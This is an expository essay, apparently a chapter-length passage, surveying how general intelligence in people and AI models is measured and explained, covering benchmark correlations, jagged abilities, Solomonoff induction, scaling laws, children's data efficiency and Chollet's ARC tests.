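| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

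He attributes the fall to specialisation, particularly the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This is plausible, but the 64% is based on four models, too few for a test of statistical significance. The newest models also score close to the maximum on older benchmarks, so the remaining differences between their scores may be mostly noise.

Later evidence from a larger sample doesn't show a collapse. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations of recent models on 12 benchmarks, four of which involve professional or agentic work. (A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once.) Every correlation between benchmarks was positive, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in July 2026. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*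 (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, but warns that many benchmarks may be measuring the same thing.

Zhu's results suggest that models have some consistent strengths beyond their overall level. He predicted models' scores on each professional benchmark from their scores on the other eleven. A simple average explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, and it reversed when he used a different family of statistical methods.

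Krakauer makes the stronger claim that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. After removing the first component from the five core benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because removing the component tends to make the remaining correlations negative anyway. With five equally correlated tests, they would all be −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive may still be informative. They include competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

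A positive manifold is a pattern in how systems differ from one another, which limits what any of these studies can show. A thousand identical copies of a brilliant person would have no manifold, because there would be no differences to correlate, yet each copy would be as generally intelligent as the original. So the manifold is evidence about what makes some systems better than others, and only indirectly about how any one system can do so many things.

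### Jagged profiles

AI researchers call a system jagged when its abilities are very uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* credits the term "jagged intelligence" to the researcher Andrej Karpathy, according to *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026). *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that match experts on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. In an extreme case, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues.

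Jaggedness can also occur within what looks like a single ability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "holes" of high error in areas where a model is good on average, and notes that a small change in wording or formatting can turn success into failure. It cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that seemed similar. A model's average score is therefore not enough to tell which tasks are safe to give it.

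Models can be much worse at some abilities than others even when there is a strong positive manifold. If three models score 40, 60 and 80 on mathematics and 4, 6 and 8 on memory, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but all three models are far worse at memory. Principal component analysis can't detect this gap because it first rescales every test to the same mean, which erases differences in level between tests. A high first component therefore doesn't show that models are well rounded.

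VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* reports that the best AI agents in 2026 scored nearly 100% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 93% on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity. They scored about 74% on both GAIA, which tests general assistants, and WebArena, which tests the use of websites, and about 65% on a benchmark of machine-learning engineering. These percentages suggest unevenness but don't measure it well, because some of the benchmarks may be harder than others. Earlier exposure to the questions can also raise scores. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training. A fair comparison would set each score against what people achieve on the same tasks, as Burnell and colleagues recommend.

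The causes of jaggedness are hard to trace in a large model because researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires or whether the model performs them. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* studies an artificial task in which the steps are known. A small network is given a board of records and has to predict features of the next one. The rule behind the boards involves five sums, but the prediction depends only on the category of one sum and on a setting carried over from earlier boards. In learning to predict, the network also learned the sums, but unevenly. This explained some, but not all, of the unevenness in its predictions, so gaps in a skill can come from gaps in the simpler skills it depends on.

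### Scoring coherence instead of the average

An average conceals this kind of unevenness because a high score in one area makes up for a low score in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that allows less compensation. It uses the generalised mean of n ability scores s₁ to sₙ:

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p penalise imbalance more heavily. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, so Fourati uses its limit, the geometric mean. A system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another has an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30, and a mean of 18 at p = −1. A system that scores 50 on both gets 50 for every value of p. Fourati's final measure, the coherence score, averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. On the ten abilities used by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5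 has an ordinary average of 58%, by Fourati's calculation, and a coherence score of 24%. GPT-4 has an ordinary average of 27% and a coherence score of 7%.

The measure makes weaknesses visible, but its exact values are not very reliable. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A replacement ten thousand times larger, still no more than 1%, would have given about 40%. He also points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, but two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

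A deeper problem is that not every ability is essential. A deaf person might score zero on auditory processing, one of the ten abilities, but no sensible measure would cut their general intelligence score by more than half as a result. Fourati's argument works for abilities that other abilities depend on, such as retaining what one learns. The score won't mean much until someone establishes which abilities those are.

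In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) order tasks by difficulty instead of listing essential abilities. In their view, a general system succeeds at nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and then fails, while a specialised system's successes are scattered across the range. They measure generality as one divided by the spread of a system's successes, and argue that this requires no hidden quantity called intelligence. The measure still depends on a scale of difficulty, and different tasks are hard for people and machines. Multiplying ten-digit numbers is difficult for a person and trivial for a calculator, so a system's successes can look scattered on a human scale and much less scattered on its own.

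### What the candidate theories predict

Cognitive architectures give the most direct explanation of the positive correlations among human abilities. In ACT-R or Soar, every task draws on the same few memories and processes, so a person with a weakness in one of them should do worse on every task that depends on it. This explanation is close to process overlap theory. The architectures also allow for uneven profiles, since people store different knowledge in those shared memories. The architectures alone don't determine how strong the correlations should be, because that depends on how much each component varies from person to person.

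Prediction at scale explains well why abilities correlate across AI models. Text covers almost every subject, so a larger network with more data should improve at most things together, and models should differ mainly in overall quality. The theory also predicts gaps where the training text has few examples or reinforcement learning gives no reward, as with GPT-4's trouble counting to 29. It explains much less about why people's abilities correlate, since people don't differ from one another in the ways large and small models do.

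For Chollet, a high score can come from efficient learning or from a lot of practice. If everyone had the same prior knowledge and experience, efficient learners would do better in every area and a manifold would appear. But developers can give a model far more practice in one area than in another, so his account predicts jagged skills. It also implies that the manifold in benchmark scores may be weak evidence of intelligence, which is similar to Ilić and Gignac's worry that their general factor might reflect achievement.

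Reward maximisation and Wang's theory both give reason to expect uneven abilities. If abilities develop because they earn reward, those that earn none should lag. If a system has limited time and memory, whatever it uses on one task is unavailable for others, and its strengths will depend on its experience. Neither theory specifically predicts a positive manifold, although Wang could reasonably expect a system with more resources to do better in general.

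Active inference makes no prediction about either pattern unless a researcher adds assumptions about how agents' models of the world differ. Universal artificial intelligence makes none either, because it describes one ideal agent, AIXI, and a positive manifold requires a population of agents that differ.

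## Learning from experience

A learner uses a limited number of cases to form expectations about unseen ones, and many of those expectations are correct. A toddler who has met four dogs can recognise a fifth of a different breed. A language model trained on a finite body of text gives sensible probabilities to sentences that nobody has written before. Memory alone is not enough for this, since a tape recorder stores sounds but can't predict new ones. A theory of general intelligence has to explain why such learning works and why children need so much less language than language models do.

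### Why experience is any guide

In 1739 the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies the expectation that unseen cases will resemble seen ones. Logic doesn't, because bread could without contradiction nourish people today and poison them tomorrow. Nor does past success, since anyone who argues that such expectations will work again because they have worked before is already assuming that the future resembles the past.

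David Wolpert gave the problem a mathematical form in the 1990s with the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose three yes-or-no features divide mushrooms into eight kinds, each either edible or poisonous. A learner has watched other people try six of them. There are four possible combinations for the remaining two kinds, and all four fit what the learner has seen. Whatever it predicts, it will get both right in one combination, one right in two, and neither right in the last. On average it gets one out of two, the same as tossing a coin. A learner that bet against every pattern would do equally well. Wolpert proved that the same holds for any learner and any number of cases, as long as only unseen cases count and every combination has equal weight.

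The equal weighting assumes that a separate fair coin toss settled whether each kind of mushroom was poisonous, so it is less neutral than it looks. Under that assumption, the first six kinds carry no information about the other two. Almost all of these imaginary worlds lack any pattern, since fewer than one in a thousand binary sequences of a given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself.

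Real environments are full of patterns. John Anderson and Lael Schooler showed in 1991 that the longer a word has been absent from *New York Times* headlines, the less likely it is to appear the next day, and that this decline has much the same shape as human forgetting. ACT-R's memory equations use this regularity by making the facts that a person has used often or recently the easiest to recall, since those facts are also the most likely to be useful again. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't prevent a learner from doing well when its assumptions match its environment in this way. A theory of intelligence has to identify the regularities that a learner relies on and show that they exist. It doesn't have to solve Hume's problem by guaranteeing that they will last.

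If every learner has to favour some environments over others, though, it is unclear how any learner could be general. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, raises the same puzzle about limited resources, which seem to force every real system to specialise. His answer is that a general system specialises in easy problems, whatever their subject, which is the same idea of generality that Dhar and colleagues use. If difficulty reflects the effort of finding a solution, solving two easy problems can take less effort than solving one hard one, so breadth may be worthwhile. Evolution would favour an animal that copes with two easy situations over one that masters a single hard one, provided that the three situations are equally common and both animals need the same total effort.

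This shows that breadth is possible with limited resources, but an animal could still achieve it with a separate trick for each situation. A single method that covers every situation would have to find any pattern that is simple enough, including patterns nobody anticipated.

### Solomonoff induction

Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test, show a short series of shapes and ask which shape comes next. As Legg and Hutter point out, the right answer is always the one that follows from the simplest pattern that fits. The test therefore rewards Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned that principle into a calculation, which became the foundation of universal artificial intelligence. The learner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and has to give a probability for the next one. It proceeds as follows:

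1. It takes as its hypotheses all the programs that read the sequence so far and output a probability for the next bit. The programs are strings of bits in one fixed programming language, in which no complete program is the beginning of another.
2. It gives each program a starting weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and every extra bit halves the weight. The rule about beginnings keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.
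3. It predicts the next bit by averaging the programs' predictions according to their weights.
4. When the bit arrives, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability which that program gave to the bit, then rescales the weights. This is Bayes' rule. A program that gave the bit no chance at all drops out.

Suppose the sequence so far is 010101 and only two programs fit it. A 10-bit program alternates forever, and a 15-bit program alternates for six bits and then prints 1s forever. The shorter program has 32 times the weight, so the learner gives a probability of 32/33, or about 97%, that the next bit is 0. If the next bit is 0, the learner can rule out the longer program.

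Solomonoff proved that this method makes a limited amount of error, even over an infinite sequence. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the true source of the data. At each step, take the difference between the learner's probability and the true one, and square it. The expected total of these squared errors is at most:

(ln 2 / 2) × K

For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the total is at most about 35. A prediction that is off by 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25, so the learner can expect to make at most 139 predictions that bad, however many it makes in all.

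The bound holds because the true program is among the hypotheses and starts with a weight of 2 to the minus K. The learner's probability for any sequence is therefore at least that fraction of the true probability, so the natural logarithm of the true probability divided by the learner's never exceeds K ln 2. The expected value of that logarithm is a sum with one term for each prediction, and each term is at least twice the expected squared error of that prediction. The total expected squared error is therefore at most half of K ln 2.

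This is a substantial reply to the no-free-lunch theorem. The learner doesn't need to know which patterns its world contains, only that some program describes them, and the cost of its ignorance is proportional to the length of that program. (The guarantee covers prediction alone. AIXI, which uses the same method to choose actions, faces further difficulties.)

However, no computer can carry out the method, because some programs run forever without producing a prediction, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. A real learner can only approximate the method, and with limited time it can't examine even a small part of the programs. Wang rejects this kind of ideal as a starting point for that reason.

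The method also depends on the learner's programming language, which partly determines what counts as simple. A translator of c bits can convert programs from one language to another, so the choice of language changes K by at most c and the bound by about 0.35c. This hardly matters over an infinite sequence, but it can greatly affect predictions over a short one. For example, in a language where the program that switches to 1s takes 2 bits and steady alternation still takes 10, the learner above would give a 1 a probability of over 99%.

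The bound is also too weak to be useful for complicated sources. If the world takes a billion bits to describe, the bound allows a total error of 347 million, equivalent to about one complete mistake per second for eleven years. A child who learns faster than that either lives in a world that is simpler than it seems or starts life with a language suited to describing that world.

### Prediction as compression

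Language models learn by a method that looks very different but optimizes nearly the same quantity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is 0.69 if the probability is 1/2, and 4.6 if it is 1/100. The average of this value over all tokens, which are words or fragments of words, is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the network's connections to lower the loss.

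The loss also measures compression. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that two people who share a predictor can encode an outcome of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so likely text takes few bits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. He thinks the other techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining creates.

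In these terms, Solomonoff's bound means that his learner would compress the data to within K bits of what someone who knew the true source could achieve. On both accounts, a pattern is real if it lets the learner encode new data in fewer bits. But Solomonoff's method searches by weighing every program, while training adjusts a single network in small steps.

Even a network with a trillion connections can be an excellent compressor if it learns quickly, because the person receiving the compressed text doesn't need to be sent the finished network. Sender and receiver can both start with the same short training program and train identical copies as the text arrives. The length of the full message is then the length of the training program plus the total loss during training.

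Active inference uses the same quantity, since Friston's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability of a sensation under the agent's model. It therefore gives the same reason to expect learning. How much experience an agent needs depends on the model it starts with, which the theory does not specify. Reward maximisation assumes an agent that already learns well and explains what it would go on to learn.

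### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that loss on new text falls as a power law in computation, data and the number of connections, a result that the podcast CoRecursive uses to explain why adding more chips worked. For computation, the law has the form:

L = (C₀ / C)^α

L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and C₀ and α are constants estimated from experiments. Kaplan and colleagues put α at about 0.05, so ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%. Later versions add a minimum loss, because part of any text is unpredictable.

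Magic, an AI company, published a recent example in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It trained four models, each with roughly ten times the computation of the one before, and tested them on research papers that were not in their training data. The loss fell from 0.527 bits per byte of text to 0.463, then 0.407, then 0.383. The first two steps each reduced it by 12%, and the last by 6%. A floor on the loss would make the gains shrink, but four points are too few to tell whether that was the reason. Magic also calculates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the best Chinese open models, needed 45 times as much computation as Magic's own method to reach the same loss on these papers. The constants in a scaling law therefore depend on the training method, and researchers have to measure them again when the method changes.

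Much of that change comes from the text. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one network design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on every pairing of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han warn that large models may be less sensitive to the quality of their text, because they have enough capacity to absorb a lot of bad text.

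Until November 2026, outsiders knew little about the losses of the leading companies' models. Pachocki then published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and at a rate of 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and has risen at a rate of about 17% a year since.

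The scaling laws relate loss to computation and data, whereas OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so the chart does not show that the laws have failed. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would test them. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, suggests an undramatic explanation, in which OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power in quick succession.

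That would fit the flat stretch before the fall. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, despite being almost three years apart. The post also reports two doubts about the measurements. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens, which affects the average loss per token. But that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't explain a fall that began in 2026.

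Models improved a great deal while loss stayed flat, so loss alone can't explain their capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) emphasises. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) finds that among open-weight reasoning models with equal loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models. Compression may explain where a model's knowledge comes from, but a theory of prediction at scale must also explain what reinforcement learning adds.

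### Why large networks generalise

A scaling law describes how well networks do on new data without explaining why they do well on it at all. Statistical learning theory has an explanation for simple learners. Suppose a learner chooses among hypotheses that each take K bits to write down, and checks them against n independent examples. With 95% confidence, its error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on the examples by at most:

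√((K ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

With 100,000 bits and a million examples, the excess is at most 19 percentage points. The reason is again Occam's razor, since there are few short hypotheses and one of them is unlikely to fit a million examples by luck. But a network with a billion connections, at 16 bits each, takes 16 billion bits to write down. The formula then gives a limit of more than 7,000 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because the excess can never be above 100.

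In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with random labels, and the networks learned the labels perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks classified new pictures well. Since they can memorise random labels, limited capacity can't be what makes them generalise. The explanation has to involve the data and the way training selects one solution among the many that fit.

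Theorists can prove this for simplified cases. In linear regression with more adjustable weights than examples, infinitely many solutions fit the examples perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes all the weights slightly at each step to reduce the error. If the weights start at zero, it arrives at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, even though the training objective doesn't favor small weights. For linear models and extremely wide networks, theorists can also derive power laws from the statistics of the data. In 2023, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues trained language models in a form that compresses well, so that K was far smaller than the number of connections suggests, and obtained nontrivial guarantees.

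These results help explain why large networks generalise, but no unified framework extends them to full-scale models, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. Theory is even less help with particular abilities. In a comment reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss curve.

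### The data gap between children and models

Two learners can reach the same skill after very different amounts of experience. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, which is about 270,000 times as many words, at three-quarters of a word per token. Patel and Han give a loose figure of hundreds of trillions of tokens for the largest current models, which would put the ratio above a million. Even OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, learned from roughly 70 times as many words as a child hears by 13.

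These ratios overstate how much text the models need. The models learn dozens of languages, organic chemistry and the tax code, which a 13-year-old has not learned. Companies also use extra text to get good results from a smaller network, which is cheaper to run. Patel and Han report that leading models train on up to 100 times as much text as would make the best use of training computation for a network of their size. In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, the tests focused heavily on grammar, and the best models trained on 100 million words outperformed some trained on trillions. None of the BabyLM models could converse like a teenager, though, so the gap between models and children seems much smaller for grammar than for knowledge and reasoning.

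One possible explanation is innate knowledge. Evolution may have given children a head start, much as a well-chosen programming language would help Solomonoff's learner. A child can inherit at most about 750 megabytes this way, the size of the three-billion-letter human genome, and most of that has nothing to do with the brain. Evolution also had no time to prepare people for reading or programming, so whatever speeds up learning those skills must be fairly general. Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths tested the idea by training a network on many artificial languages to give it a bias toward certain linguistic structures. It could then learn new artificial languages from a handful of examples. The head start helped much less with ordinary English, which suggests that those particular biases are only a small part of what a child brings to learning a language.

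Another explanation is that children get much more data than a word count suggests. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. That comes to about 100 trillion bytes, close to the size of Qwen3's training text. However, most of what the eye takes in is nearly identical to what it saw a moment earlier. Children who are blind from birth also become fluent speakers, so vision can't be essential to learning a language from so few words.

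It may still help with individual words. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on a small child's head and the speech it recorded. When they gave the network a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Children can also choose what to look at and ask about, and choosing well can greatly reduce the data they need. Someone looking for a cut-off between 1 and 1,000 can find it with ten yes-or-no questions by halving the range each time, but would usually need hundreds of random examples. Nobody has established how much of the gap this accounts for, and children learn many words they merely overhear.

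The brain may also have a better learning algorithm. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, all of which imply that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. This suggests plenty of room for better algorithms, but not necessarily ones that learn from less data, since a new method could need less computation but more text. BabyLM is a better test of data efficiency because every competitor has the same limit on text. Its early winners combined an improved network design with many passes over the same words, so part of their success came from using more computation in place of more data. Large companies have had less reason to do this while new text was available. According to Patel and Han, dozens of passes over a carefully filtered collection work less well than a single larger collection of lower quality.

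The data gap is central to Chollet's account, in which a learner is more efficient if it needs less prior knowledge and less experience to acquire a skill. The child learns from few words, but that doesn't show which learner is more efficient, because the comparison must also include how much a newborn already knows, and no one has a good way to measure that.

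## Solving unfamiliar tasks by forming and combining concepts

People can often solve problems of a kind they have never met. Someone without a rolling pin may roll out pastry with a wine bottle, having noticed that the job needs something smooth, heavy and round. They have learned about bottles and pastry from experience, but not about using one on the other. François Chollet considers this ability central to intelligence, and has proposed a definition of intelligence and a series of tests for it.

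### Skill relative to information

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can buy skill at any task they know about in advance. They can build in the answers, as with a chess program that contains a library of openings, or they can supply unlimited practice. Either way, the skill reveals little about how the system would cope with a task that its developers did not foresee. Chollet therefore divides skill by the information that went into it. For a single task, the measure has roughly this form:

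(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

He defines the last three terms by reference to the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

- Priors are the fraction of that program which the system's starting state already supplies. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task hardly counts.
- Experience is the fraction that practice supplies. It includes only information that is relevant and new to the system, so a fast learner pays nothing for repeated lessons, while a slow learner pays for each one it needed.
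- Generalisation difficulty is the fraction still missing when someone combines the system's starting state with the simplest program that fits the practice examples.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees the label "false" at −0.75 and "true" at 0.15. One of the simplest programs that fits both points answers "true" for every positive number, and it gets the next point wrong, which is "true" at −0.1. A longer program that stores the points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The simplest summary of the past can discard something that the future requires. (Solomonoff's learner is less exposed to this problem, because it keeps every program that fits and not just the shortest.)

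Suppose the shortest solution to a task takes 1,000 bits, two systems both reach a skill of 0.9, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.7. System A starts with 100 relevant bits and gains 200 from practice, so it scores 0.9 × 0.7 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2.1. System B starts with 500 and gains 400, so it scores 0.9 × 0.7 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.7. By this measure, A is three times as intelligent as B, even though their skill is equal. Under the full definition the gap is wider, because B's built-in knowledge also lowers the generalisation difficulty for B. If B had only 100 bits of the solution left to work out, its difficulty would be 0.1 and its score would fall to 0.1.

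The complete measure averages such scores over a range of tasks, weighted by how much people value each one. Chollet uses human tasks because he thinks that human intelligence is specialised and that an absolute scale like Legg and Hutter's makes no sense. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a crude rule of thumb at finding the longest route.

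Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that such a broad notion reduces to it.

The formula also treats old knowledge awkwardly. A physicist who uses ideas from physics to solve an engineering problem has large priors for that problem, and so scores lower than a novice who reaches the same skill after the same practice. That is reasonable if the aim is to separate the ability to learn from what someone has already learned. But reusing old concepts is a large part of how people handle unfamiliar tasks, and the formula lowers the score for it without explaining how it works.

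### The ARC tests

Chollet published the theory with a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid, choosing the size of the answer grid and getting every square right. In one task, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. In another, the answer is the shape that appears most often.

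The tasks avoid language and anything people learn at school. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge: a sense of objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and simple geometry such as inside and outside. People seem to have this knowledge from birth or soon after. By relying only on it, Chollet tries to hold priors constant. He also gives only a few examples per task, to hold constant the experience a test-taker gets within it.

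The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 has tasks in which several rules interact. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore to work out the goal. To keep the games distinct, its designers checked whether one program that played two of them could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. If it could, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games were probably too similar.

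In a 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues, people averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks of version 1. In ARC Prize's own sessions, they averaged about 60% on version 2. The best models now score much higher. The table gives ARC Prize's November 2026 scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, plus the model's result in the standard setup for version 3 from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Version | Task | People | GPT-6.2 |
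|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | infer a rule from a few examples | 64% on average | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | combine several interacting rules | about 60% on average | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | discover a game's rules and goal | people have solved every game | 100%, or 70.3% in the standard setup |

Scores on version 3 compare the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline, so they reflect efficiency as well as success. The model scored its 100% with software that preserves its reasoning between moves. This software makes a large difference, as it did for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the software and its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the standard setup at maximum effort. Human players remember their thoughts between moves, so the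 setup that preserves reasoning seems the fairer comparison with people, although the score then reflects both the model and the software. In the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

Costs have also changed quickly. The winner of ARC Prize's 2025 competition, which limits computing power, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 a task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system without those limits that reached 72.9% at $38.99 a task. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25%, again on limited hardware.

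Competition systems can now do ARC-AGI-2 tasks for less than it costs to pay people. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each correct task. At about five minutes a task, that comes to between $11 and $13 for each task they solved. On ARC-AGI-3, people cost less than Astra, whose best run cost almost $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That would be $125 a game even if the run had covered all of the roughly 150 games planned for the benchmark, and it covered only some of them. Human testers received about $18 a game.

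### What a high score shows

In 2019 Chollet suggested that if a program could score at human level on ARC, people could instruct a computer by showing it a few examples, for a wide range of tasks that normally require human intelligence. He called this highly speculative and expected progress on the test to show whether he was right. ARC Prize has since drawn narrower conclusions. ARC Prize (2025) interpreted the 2024 results as marking the arrival of reasoning models, and the 2025 results as demonstrating refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly revises a candidate answer. According to Faisal, the organisers now think that leading models can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. They plan a fourth version for early 2027, which will test whether a system can create new ideas.

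According to Chollet's own theory, though, a high score is weak evidence of intelligence unless the testers also know how much knowledge the system started with. In his 2019 paper, he warned against using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. The test limits the examples within a task but not what a model learned beforehand, and language models have been trained on trillions of words, very likely including many puzzles in the ARC format and people's explanations of how to solve them.

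ARC Prize compares the efficiency of people and machines by cost per task, but this doesn't measure how efficiently they learn. Cost mostly reflects computation, which Chollet treats as a separate kind of efficiency. A system could be cheap to run because it already knows nearly everything relevant, but it would then score badly on his formula. So the results show that models can solve tasks whose exact rules are new to them, but not that they learn as efficiently as people.

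Small models provide cleaner evidence on that point. Faisal mentions one with 76 million connections, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It is thousands of times smaller than a leading language model and has no general knowledge from the internet, although it presumably had far more practice on ARC-style tasks than a person gets.

### Forming concepts

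A solver needs the concepts "rebound" and "obstacle" to recognise that a line rebounds off an obstacle. Pickett and colleagues stressed that a general system has to develop its own representations, which is hard. A camera produces millions of brightness values, and nothing in them marks where a cup ends and the table begins. ARC mostly avoids this difficulty by giving solvers a tidy grid of symbols, and version 3 was deliberately designed to test reasoning rather than perception.

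One explanation is that a concept is worth having if it makes experience shorter to describe. Suppose a pattern of 40 symbols appears ten times in a stream of data. Writing it out each time takes 400 symbols, while defining it once and then using a two-symbol name takes about 60. In 2005, Marc Pickett and Tim Oates built the Cruncher, a program that created new categories whenever doing so shortened the total description. Those categories could then serve as parts of larger ones.

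Neural networks also form concepts. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues trained a network on ten million unlabeled images from YouTube videos, and one of its units learned to respond strongly to cat faces. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern appeared in response to photographs of the bridge and to its name in several languages. When the researchers amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. The Anthropic result is more informative because it shows that the pattern affected what the model did.

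Compression can't fully explain which concepts an agent forms, because the concepts that save the most space aren't always the ones the agent needs. Leaving a snake out of a description of long grass would hardly affect the description, because the snake takes up so little of the scene, but a walker needs to notice it. Whether a category is useful depends partly on what the agent is trying to do, and reward maximisation explains this dependence better than prediction does.

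A model's concepts can also differ from the ones people would use. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) studies groups of tasks that have different rules but share an idea, such as being inside or outside a region. The models' internal activity had some structure across tasks, but that structure reflected the operations the tasks required more than the ideas behind them. A model may therefore represent two tasks that involve recolouring shapes more similarly than two tasks that involve enclosure. Grouping tasks by operation may be a good way to solve them, but it might make it harder to carry an idea from one kind of task to a very different kind.

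### Analogy

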